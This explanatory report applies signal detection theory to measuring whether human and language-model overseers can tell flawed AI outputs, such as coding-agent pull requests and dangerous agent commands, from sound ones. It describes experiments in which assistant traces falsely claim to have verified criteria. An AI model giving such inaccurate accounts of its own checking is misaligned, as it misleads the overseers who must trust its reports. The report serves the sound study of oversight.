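# Measuring whether human overseers can tell good AI outputs from bad

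## What an overseer decides, and why accuracy is a poor score

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity to reduce risk, in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. This covers both a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient and a developer who watches a model's performance drift over weeks. Much of the work consists of looking at one output and deciding whether to let it through, many times a day. In this report, the person who decides is the overseer, and the decision is a verdict.

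*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that oversight cannot be effective unless overseers reliably detect errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists other requirements: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. But an overseer who has the power and the will to intervene, but cannot recognise a bad output, can only intervene at random. The ability to tell good outputs from bad is therefore worth measuring separately, and the most easily available figures, such as the share of outputs approved or the share of verdicts that were right, do not measure it.

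### A reviewer and a code change

Suppose a software team uses a coding agent, an AI system that edits code in response to plain-language requests. When the agent finishes, it submits a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only once someone merges it into the project. A reviewer reads the change, perhaps runs it, and accepts or rejects it. The change is either sound or flawed, where flawed means that it contains an error by whatever standard serves as the truth. In daily work, the reviewer doesn't have access to that truth when deciding. Measuring how well reviewers judge therefore requires changes that someone else has already established to be sound or flawed.

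Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, set up something close to this in a laboratory. Their 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks on two others. On the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome, or 39%. This standard is slightly stricter than rejecting the code, since a participant who suspected a problem but could not fix it counted as having failed. The share ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a figure like this depends as much on the chosen defects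 as on the people looking for them.

Two possible states of the change and two possible verdicts give four outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed change** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound change** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Here, the signal is a flaw in the AI's output. Psychologists call the fourth outcome a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. The name is confusing here because the overseer is accepting the output.

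Three proportions summarise the table:

- The **hit rate** is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer rejects.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects.
- The **base rate** is the share of all outputs that are flawed.

The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-acceptance rate is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to describe the overseer's behaviour. The base rate depends on the AI system and the work it receives, not on the overseer.

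Researchers label the table differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Subtracting each rate from one and swapping the two gives the rates with rejection as the reference point. For example, people who accept 70% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice reject 60% of the incorrect advice, which is their hit rate, and 30% of the correct advice, which is their false-alarm rate.

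### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Write *p* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = pH + (1-p)(1-F)$$

Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes and 100 of them are flawed. A reviewer who accepts everything is right about the 900 sound changes and scores 90% accuracy without catching any flaws. A second reviewer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. She catches 60 flawed changes and wrongly sends back 90 sound ones, which makes 870 correct verdicts, or 87% accuracy. Her accuracy is lower, but fewer than 5% of the changes she accepts are flawed, compared with 10% for the first reviewer.

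| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Approval rate | Flawed changes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100 |
| Rejects 15% at random | 15% | 15% | 78% | 85% | 85 |
| Discerning but fallible | 60% | 10% | 87% | 85% | 40 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0 |

Rearranging the formula shows that a reviewer beats the rubber stamp on accuracy only when *H*/*F* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. The hit rate must be more than nine times the false-alarm rate when one change in ten is flawed, and more than 99 times when one in a hundred is. So as the AI improves and flaws become rarer, a fallible reviewer finds it harder to outscore the rubber stamp. The second reviewer's ratio is six, so she does so only when more than one change in seven is flawed.

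Whether she is really more useful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. She caught 60 flaws but made 90 needless rejections, so, leaving aside her own time, she is more useful if a merged flaw does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. A security hole obviously does, but a clumsy variable name may not. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, which hardly any team would do if asked.

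Testing reviewers on a set that is half flawed and half sound correctly gives a score of 50% to a reviewer who approves everything. But accuracy on a balanced set still mixes the ability to see flaws with the readiness to reject. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on signal detection theory gives an example from a memory test that applies directly to review. One reviewer rejects 84% of flawed changes and 16% of sound ones, and scores 84%. Another rejects 98% of flawed changes and 50% of sound ones, and scores 74%. Under the simplest version of the theory, the two distinguish flawed from sound changes equally well, but the second needs less evidence before rejecting.

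Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found this pattern in overseers that were themselves language models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of them correct and half in breach of one of the user's criteria. The researchers varied how elaborate an account of supposed checking came with each recommendation, and whether the customer reviews supplied as evidence were labelled with the restaurant they described. Without the labels, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most elaborate one. The drop came from the models rejecting more of the good recommendations, 60% instead of 39%. They rejected 99% to 100% of the bad ones throughout, and their estimated ability to separate good from bad did not fall. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always on display, so the experiment does not show what would happen with well-hidden errors.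 The cause of low accuracy matters in practice because a team needs a more capable overseer if the current one cannot see flaws, but if the overseer is too suspicious, the team needs to change how much proof it demands.

### Approval and agreement

The approval rate is even easier to collect because it needs no ground truth, but for the same reason it can't show whether a reviewer tells good changes from bad. In the table above, the discerning reviewer and the one who rejects at random both approve 85% of changes. The perfect reviewer approves 90%, as would someone who rejected every tenth change without reading it.

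Anthropic has published both an approval rate and a direct test of detection for its coding agent, Claude Code, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, which the company takes as a hint that many people approve by reflex. That may be true, but it can't be established from the approval rate alone, because if 3% of the commands deserved refusal, users who made no mistakes would also approve 97%. Users also reject 39% of Claude's plans, presumably in some cases only because they wanted something else.

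The direct test is much more informative. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a hit rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test. A hit rate alone can be gamed in the opposite way from accuracy, since an overseer who refuses everything scores 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, says that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". It proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting how many of the true statements people wrongly change.

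Another difficulty with pull requests in real projects is that many recorded outcomes are not judgments of quality. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 9,799 pull requests that coding agents had submitted and that had at least one human comment. Maintainers had merged 63% of them. Of the 353 rejected ones that the researchers read closely, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31.2% had closed for workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining third had no visible reason. Counting all those rejections as caught flaws would overstate both the reviewers' hits and the agents' errors.

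A record of review also doesn't guarantee that a person looked. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human authors. But in one project described in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to fix slow code, 162 of 283 agent pull requests each had a single outside comment, which was posted from a maintainer's account and began with a statement that a crew of AI agents had made the review. Across that study, acceptance varied more with the repository and the type of account than with the coded properties of the fix.

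Agreement with the AI is also a poor score. When the output under review is the AI's own proposal, accepting it means agreeing with the AI, so the agreement rate is just the approval rate. Sometimes a team adds a second AI that gives its own verdict on each change. A reviewer who copies those verdicts agrees with the second AI 100% of the time, has exactly the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, and contributes nothing. High agreement is still a reasonable cue to look closer. *Guidance on AI and data protection*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats counts of accepted and rejected outputs as a key part of monitoring. It warns that decisions may count in law as fully automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because even a conscientious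 reviewer will agree about 99% of the time with a system that is right 99% of the time.

### Three questions in place of one

A single score is a poor measure because it combines sensitivity, which is how well the overseer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, with response bias, which is how ready the overseer is to reject. Langer and colleagues describe response bias as the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. Results from Anthropic's testers show how easily the two can be confused. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They may have stopped noticing danger, or they may have still noticed it but become readier to approve. If refusals of safe commands fell just as steeply, a greater readiness to approve would be the likelier explanation. If those refusals held steady, the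 testers had lost some of their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

A team might send every doubtful verdict to a second reviewer, but this helps only if overseers feel doubtful when they are wrong. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a successful repair, a gap too small to act on. Time was a better clue, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they did not. Because a rating out of 5 is not a probability, these data cannot be used to check calibration, which is whether people are right as often as their confidence implies. Calibration is separate from whether confidence is higher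 on correct verdicts than on wrong ones.

AI laboratories need these answers because they train and evaluate models on human judgments of outputs. If the judges cannot tell a plausible wrong answer from a right one, the training rewards plausibility. Employers who have a person check an AI system's outputs before they take effect need the two error rates to work out whether the checking is worthwhile. Chen and colleagues made this calculation for their model overseers. Adding a detailed account of checking cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms by 21 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

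Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources. The audit toolkit from the ICO, the British regulator, has some of each. On its *Human review* page, the ICO asks organisations to log every override with its reasons, and suggests "mystery shopping", in which they give reviewers deliberately misleading information. Organisations can use these planted flaws to measure a hit rate. To measure a false-alarm rate too, they would have to include outputs they know to be sound and count how many the reviewers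 reject.

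## Sensitivity and response bias in accepting or rejecting outputs

A test that mixes known flawed outputs with known sound ones gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each overseer. Signal detection theory converts these into separate measures of sensitivity and response bias. The conversion relies on a simple model of how a person judges an output, and it can mislead where that model is wrong.

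### A noisy impression and a threshold

Suppose that reading a code change gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. This impression is noisy. Some sound changes look suspicious because they use an unusual library or touch a delicate file, and some flawed changes look tidy. The reviewer's attention also varies, so the same change might look worse on Monday than on Tuesday. The impressions from many sound changes form one distribution, and those from many flawed changes form another, centred on a stronger impression of wrongness. The reviewer makes mistakes because the two distributions overlap.

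The simplest version of the model assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. The impression has no natural unit, so the convention is to measure it in standard deviations, with zero at the average sound change. The distance from zero up to the average flawed change is the sensitivity, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime".

The reviewer has only her impression to go on. She sets a threshold, *k*, and rejects every change that looks worse than *k*. Her hit rate is the share of the flawed distribution above *k*, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the sound distribution above *k*:

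$$H = \Phi(d' - k), \qquad F = \Phi(-k)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Its inverse, *z*, turns a share back into a position, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Applying *z* to both equations gives *z*(*H*) = *d'* − *k* and *z*(*F*) = −*k*. Subtracting the second from the first makes the threshold drop out:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

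The threshold *k* would be an awkward measure of response bias, because a sensible place for it depends on how far apart the distributions are. The usual measure is the distance from *k* to the halfway point between the two averages, where an impression is equally common among flawed and sound changes:

$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A positive *c* means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before rejecting, and a negative *c* means she rejects readily. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists the commands for both formulas in common software, and each formula takes one line of a spreadsheet.

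The table applies the formulas to five reviewers. All but the reluctant one appeared in the previous section.

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d'* | *c* | Accuracy, half flawed | Accuracy, 10% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 84% | 84% |
| Reluctant to reject | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 74% | 93% |
| Quick to reject | 98% | 50% | 2.1 | −1.0 | 74% | 55% |
| Discerning but fallible | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
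| Rejects 15% at random | 15% | 15% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 78% |

The reluctant reviewer misses half of the flaws and the even-handed one misses about a sixth, yet under this model they are equally able to tell flawed outputs from good ones. Ranking reviewers by accuracy can even put a less able reviewer ahead of a more able one. On a balanced test, the discerning but fallible reviewer narrowly outscores the reluctant one, although her *d'* is half a standard deviation lower.

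Factories had to distinguish inspectors' ability from their threshold for rejecting items long before AI. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. Managers adopted remedies that would have failed if the inspectors had become less able to see faults. In medicine, different thresholds partly explained why radiologists disagreed about the same X-ray. Radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low threshold, then recheck the suspicious ones with a high threshold. A team could review an agent's code in the same two passes.

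### The ROC curve, unequal variances and ratings

The reluctant reviewer could raise her hit rate from 50% to 84% by lowering her threshold, but her false-alarm rate would rise from 2.3% to 16%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates for every threshold from strict to lax, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. It runs from 0% on both to 100% on both. If a reviewer has no ability to see flaws, the two rates are always equal and the curve is a straight diagonal line. The better a reviewer is at seeing flaws, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner.

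The area under the curve measures sensitivity regardless of where the reviewer sets her threshold. It runs from 0.5 for no ability to 1 for perfect ability. If a reviewer saw pairs of changes, one flawed and one sound, and had to pick the flawed one in each, the area is the share of pairs she would get right. Under the equal-variance model, the area is Φ(*d'*/√2), so a *d'* of 2 corresponds to getting 92% of pairs right. A team could test reviewers on such pairs and avoid the threshold altogether, though reviewers in real projects seldom have a sound version to compare with.

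Equal variance is the model's least plausible assumption. Flawed outputs probably vary more than sound ones, since some crash immediately and others fail only on rare inputs, such as leap days. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some silent defects were far easier to find and fix than others. If flawed outputs have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s* instead of 1, then *z*(*H*) = (*m* − *k*)/*s*, and *d'* depends on the threshold *k*.

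If *m* = 2 and *s* = 1.5, the reviewer with a threshold of 0.5 rejects 84% of flawed changes and 31% of sound ones, and the formula gives a *d'* of 1.5. With a threshold of 2, she rejects 50% and 2.3%, and the formula gives 2.0. Her ability hasn't changed, but anyone who calculated *d'* before and after would report that it had risen by a third. The second pair of rates is also identical to the reluctant reviewer's, so no one could tell from her verdicts which model was right, because a single pair of rates gives one point and many curves pass through it.

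To find the shape of the curve, the overseer has to give ratings. Suppose that the reviewer rates each change from 1 (surely sound) to 6 (surely flawed). Counting every rating of 2 or more as a rejection gives one pair of rates, counting every rating of 3 or more gives another, and so on, for five points in all. After conversion to *z* values, the points should lie roughly on a straight line:

$$z(H) = \frac{m}{s} + \frac{1}{s}\, z(F)$$

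The slope is the standard deviation of the sound outputs divided by that of the flawed ones. A slope of 1 supports the equal-variance model, and a slope well below 1 means that flawed outputs vary more. The area under the fitted curve is then

$$A_z = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{intercept}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{slope}^2}}\right)$$

which comes to 0.87 for the reviewer in the example, whichever threshold she uses. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend *A_z* over *d'* wherever ratings make it possible. They are cooler about *A'*, a popular formula that estimates the area from a single pair of rates without assuming normal distributions. It has other faults, and it gives 0.89 in one of their examples where the normal model gives 0.92. These ratings concern the output, and differ from an overseer's confidence in a verdict already given, which needs measures of its own.

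### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

An output leaves an impression of strength *x*. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more common that impression is among flawed outputs than among sound ones. Multiplying it by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate, gives the odds that this particular output is flawed. Rejecting pays when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The overseer should therefore reject whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than

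$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Each cost is the whole difference between the wrong verdict and the right one on the same output, including any benefit that the right verdict would have brought. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at *x* is *d'*(*x* − *d'*/2). At the threshold this is just *d'* times *c*, so the ideal criterion is

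$$c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use another method to find the best threshold. They calculate the average payoff for each possible threshold, with separate payoffs for hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances, and choose the one with the highest average.

Suppose that 5% of outputs are flawed, the two mistakes are equally bad and *d'* is 2. Then β* is 0.95/0.05 = 19, its logarithm is 2.94, and *c** is 1.47. Even with good sensitivity and this optimal threshold, a reviewer catches only 32% of the flawed outputs and rejects 0.7% of the sound ones. Rejecting more outputs would add more false alarms than it removed misses, because there are 19 sound outputs for every flawed one.

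If a miss instead costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, β* falls to 0.95 and *c** to −0.03, almost exactly halfway between the distributions. The same reviewer should then catch 85% of the flaws and reject 16% of the sound outputs. The table gives the results for 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed, with costs in units of one false alarm.

| Policy (*d'* = 2) | Flaws caught | Sound outputs rejected | Total cost, miss = 1 | Total cost, miss = 20 |
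|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Ideal for equal costs | 16 | 6 | 40 | 688 |
| Ideal when a miss costs 20 | 42 | 157 | 164 | 309 |

A low catch rate alone is therefore poor evidence of low ability. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused few of the dangerous commands, but each tester saw only one in a whole session. People who expect danger to be that rare tend to want strong evidence before they refuse. Requiring that much evidence was surely too strict when the command was destructive, but it would be a problem with the testers' threshold for refusing rather than their ability to recognize danger.

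The ideal threshold becomes more extreme as the reviewer's ability falls. With a *d'* of 1, 5% flawed outputs and both kinds of mistake considered equally bad, *c** is 2.94 and the ideal reviewer catches fewer than 1% of the flaws. A reviewer in this position could reasonably approve everything. If the team finds that unacceptable, it must consider approving a flawed output worse than rejecting a good one.

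The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative harm of the two errors at which a reviewer's threshold would be ideal. The discerning but fallible reviewer in the first table has a *d'* of 1.53 and a *c* of 0.51, and one in ten of the changes she sees is flawed. Her threshold would be ideal if missing a flaw were about four times as bad as needlessly rejecting a good change. A team can compare that ratio with its own judgment of how much worse a missed flaw is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance on AI as a threshold too lenient towards the AI's output for the stakes.

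Missed flaws vary in cost, and a reviewer who can't tell which kind she might be looking at should average the costs first, then work out the best threshold for that average. Lynn and colleagues give the example of a person who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle or drive to work, when the rain may turn out light or heavy. The best threshold for the average cost of getting wet differs from the average of the best thresholds for light and heavy rain. In review, suppose that half of all missed flaws cost 1 unit and half cost 39. The average cost is 20, so the best *c* is still −0.03. If the reviewer instead worked out the best threshold for each kind of flaw and averaged the two, she would get a *c* of 0.56 and catch 67% of the flaws instead of 85%.

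Real people don't place their thresholds like this. Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs, and memory researchers have found that people are also slow to adapt when the base rate changes. They suggest this is partly because people differ in their attitude to risk. An employer who tells reviewers that missed flaws now matter much more should expect their thresholds to move somewhat in the right direction, and should measure how far.

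### Five language models and the accounts of work they read

Chen, Zheng and colleagues used *d'* and *c* to find out why overseers' accuracy fell in the restaurant experiment described in the previous section. In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that meets criteria for budget, food and service. The overseer sees four candidates, seven customer review excerpts and an AI assistant's recommendation. The bad version of the recommendation names a restaurant that is too expensive, and in one of the excerpts a customer complains about an $80 meal for two.

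Chen and colleagues call the assistant's account of its own work a trace, and they wrote the traces from templates at four levels. The lowest level had no trace. The concise trace had four steps, and the detailed trace listed the criteria one by one, each marked as satisfied. The longest added a statement that the assistant had re-examined one criterion, which in the bad recommendations was the one the restaurant failed. Five models judged the good and bad versions of every task three times at each level, both with and without labels tying each excerpt to a restaurant. This produced 4,560 judgments, 4,551 of them usable. No human judged any of the tasks, so the experiment is evidence about language models only.

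The results without labels, pooled over the five models, were as follows.

| Trace | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false verification | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues tested the common worry that a polished account of checking makes an overseer gullible, and did not find that effect. They found that sensitivity (*d'*) stayed near 2.4 to 2.7, though it was a little lower for the concise trace, while the criterion shifted towards rejection. Each step up in the trace multiplied the odds of rejecting a good recommendation by 1.44 (95% CI 1.28 to 1.63).

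Longer traces affected the models very differently. False alarms rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the longest one for Alibaba's Qwen model, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax's and from 37% to 58% for Google's Gemma. Two Claude Opus models from Anthropic started lower and rose by 8 and 11 percentage points, increases too small to distinguish from chance. The labels cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. Without them, the models explained about 60% of false alarms by saying they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With them, no model gave that reason, but longer traces still led to more false alarms from Qwen, MiniMax and Gemma. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer rejected a good recommendation because no review confirmed one of the criteria. Qwen was also almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted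 one.

The rise in false alarms is well supported, since leaving out any one of the 19 tasks barely changes it. The claim that *d'* stayed flat is much less well supported, because the hit rates are so close to 100%.

### Rates of zero and one

An overseer who rejects every flawed output in a test has a hit rate of 1, and *z*(1) is infinite. So is *d'*, unless the false-alarm rate is also extreme. Nobody supposes that the overseer would never miss a flaw, only that the test was too short or too easy to catch one being missed. The usual repair is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each cell of the table of outcomes:

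$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{flawed outputs} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{sound outputs} + 1}$$

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the log-linear rule with an alternative that replaces only rates of 0 and 1, changing them to 1/(2*N*) and 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of trials behind the rate. He simulated thousands of observers with known *d'*. The log-linear rule was usually more accurate and always underestimated *d'*, while the alternative could err in either direction. Both were inaccurate when the simulated observer had an extreme threshold. With a true *d'* of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the alternative gave an average estimate of 0.56.

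The correction yields a finite *d'*, but its value depends partly on the length of the test. A reviewer who catches 20 of 20 flaws and rejects 3 of 20 sound outputs gets a *d'* of 2.95. A reviewer who catches 200 of 200 and rejects 30 of 200 has the same raw rates but gets 3.84.

Unequal numbers of flawed and sound outputs cause a worse problem. If a reviewer accepts 10 flawed outputs and 90 sound ones without reading any of them, the corrected rejection rates are 0.5/11 and 0.5/91, which give a *d'* of 0.85. With equal numbers, the two corrected rates would match and *d'* would be zero, as it should be. A tester who wants a realistic base rate can instead follow the convention that Stanislaw and Todorov describe, which sets *d'* to zero whenever both rates are 0 or both are 1.

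Chen and colleagues used the log-linear correction, and its effect can be worked out from their figures. Without labels, each trace level had about 285 bad recommendations (five models × 19 tasks × three runs). The models missed about four of these with no trace and none with the detailed trace. The corrected hit rates, 281.5/286 (98.4%) and 285.5/286 (99.8%), are close, but their *z* values are 2.15 and 2.92. That rise of 0.77 more than offset the 0.53 that *d'* lost through the extra false alarms.

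So the flat *d'* rests on roughly four misses. If the models had again missed four bad recommendations when given the detailed trace, *d'* would have been 1.90 instead of 2.66, and the natural conclusion would have been that long traces impair an overseer's judgment. A single miss would have given 2.31. Even if traces had no effect on misses, all four would have occurred without the trace about one time in 16. That figure assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent, which they aren't.

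Pooling adds to the uncertainty. Stanislaw and Todorov advise against combining observers unless their sensitivity and response bias are similar, and Qwen and the Claude models differed greatly in bias. Taken separately, each model had 57 bad recommendations per trace level. The published rates and criteria imply that Qwen's *d'* fell from about 2.2 with no trace to 0.7 with the longest, while Gemma's rose from about 1.9 to 2.2. Qwen's fall is also unreliable. Qwen rejected every bad recommendation at both levels, so its *z*(*H*) was determined by the correction alone, and its false-alarm rate of 96% is in the range where Hautus found the largest underestimates. An overseer that rejects all of the bad work and nearly all of the good work could have either high or low sensitivity.

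A test of whether traces change sensitivity needs flaws that overseers sometimes miss. Chen and colleagues themselves propose making the errors harder to find. Hautus recommends ratings as another solution, because with several rating levels, at least some points on the ROC curve usually have hit and false-alarm rates between 0 and 1.

### People whose thresholds move with the interface

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that people's response criterion shifted. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words, some of which were chosen to mislead. A control group worked alone. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, another also got an explanation, and the third also got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got help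 in exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

A hit in this study is finding a theme that is really there, so the criterion (*c*) measures how much evidence people wanted before they declared a theme present. It does not translate directly into how readily they would reject a flawed output. Compared with the control group, *c* was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, by 0.34 with the explanation and by 0.21 with the exploration tools. The group without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group in *c*. Accuracy and *d'* did not differ significantly between the groups.

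The baseline *c* was 1.16, so people were already reluctant to declare a theme. If *d'* were 1, a drop in *c* from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes that people found from 25% to 37%, and the share of absent themes that they wrongly declared present from 5% to 9%. Benk and Miller have forensic work in mind, where declaring a match can mean accusing someone. Nearly doubling the rate of false matches would matter a good deal there, and an evaluation that compared only accuracy could miss the increase.

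Participants who knew more about the task had a higher *d'* but the same criterion as everyone else. Benk and Miller conclude from this that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but the data don't establish this, because the participants were members of the public and none did the task professionally. Each person also judged only 20 puzzles, ten of them in training with feedback, so individual estimates of *d'* are very rough and the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups. The evidence for a shift in the criterion is better. The shift appeared in all three groups that saw recommendations, and the criterion fell further between training and testing in the group given only the recommendation and the group given an explanation.

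## Whether judging an AI's answer is a type-1 or a type-2 task

Benk and Miller's participants judged sets of words, and the language models in Chen and colleagues' experiment judged an assistant's answer to a question about restaurants. Both studies used *d'* and *c*. But deciding whether someone else's answer is right looks like a judgment about a judgment, and psychologists analyze those with a separate branch of signal detection theory. Whether oversight belongs in that branch affects what a test has to record and which formulas apply.

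In a type-1 task, an observer decides which of two states the world is in. A radiologist does a type-1 task when she looks at an X-ray and says whether a bone is broken. In a type-2 task, the observer judges whether a decision was correct. If the radiologist adds that she is only fairly sure, she is doing a type-2 task about her own diagnosis.

Psychologists were collecting confidence ratings by the 1880s, and in 1911 Henmon reported that confident answers tended to be more accurate but that confidence was not a reliable guide to accuracy. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) traces the "type 2" label to Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner, who applied signal detection theory to confidence ratings in 1959. In 2003, Galvin and colleagues showed how the statistics of the type-2 task follow from those of the underlying type-1 task.

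The type-2 task has its own table of outcomes, which *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a review of clinical studies, sets beside the type-1 table:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decision** | Type-2 hit | Type-2 miss |
| **Wrong decision** | Type-2 false alarm | Type-2 correct rejection |

The rows no longer show whether the bone is fractured, because correct diagnoses of fractured and healthy bones both go in the top row.

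Psychologists don't fully agree on whether the decisions being judged must be one's own. Fleming and Lau define the ability in question as distinguishing one's own correct judgments from incorrect ones. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, also include evaluations of other people under metacognition, the general term for thinking about thinking. Checking an AI's answer fits the broader definition but not the narrower one.

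### Three descriptions of the same job

Suppose an AI system reads an X-ray and reports "no fracture". A radiologist looks at both the image and the report, rejects the report, and says how sure she is. We can describe her task in three ways.

She may be detecting flaws, in which case the task is type-1. She is deciding whether the report is flawed or sound, and the report is a thing in the world, like the bone.

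The overseer may be judging the AI's decision. In that case, the AI has done a type-1 task, and the overseer is doing the corresponding type-2 task on its behalf.

The overseer may instead be judging her own verdict. Her type-1 task is then to accept or reject the report. Saying how likely that choice is to be right is a type-2 task in the strict sense.

| Description | Data needed for each output | Question it answers |
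|---|---|---|
| Detecting flaws | Whether the output is flawed; the verdict | Does she reject the outputs that deserve it? |
| Judging the AI's decision | The true state of the case; the AI's answer; the verdict | Can she tell when the AI has gone wrong, and from what information? |
| Judging her own verdict | Whether the output is flawed; the verdict; her confidence in it | Does she know which of her verdicts to doubt? |

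Detecting flaws and judging the AI's decision use the same counts, provided that "flawed" means "gives the wrong answer". Each wrong decision by the AI is then one flawed output. The only difference is in the labels, because the type-2 convention, like the one in *Beyond AI advice*, treats trusting a correct decision as the hit. Switching between the conventions leaves *d'* unchanged, because *z*(1 − *x*) = −*z*(*x*):

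$$z(1-F) - z(1-H) = z(H) - z(F) = d'$$

Treating the judgment as type-1 or type-2 gives the same score unless the ground truth also covers the AI's reasoning. The scores can then differ, because an AI can reach the right diagnosis through a bad argument, which makes its report flawed even though its decision was correct.

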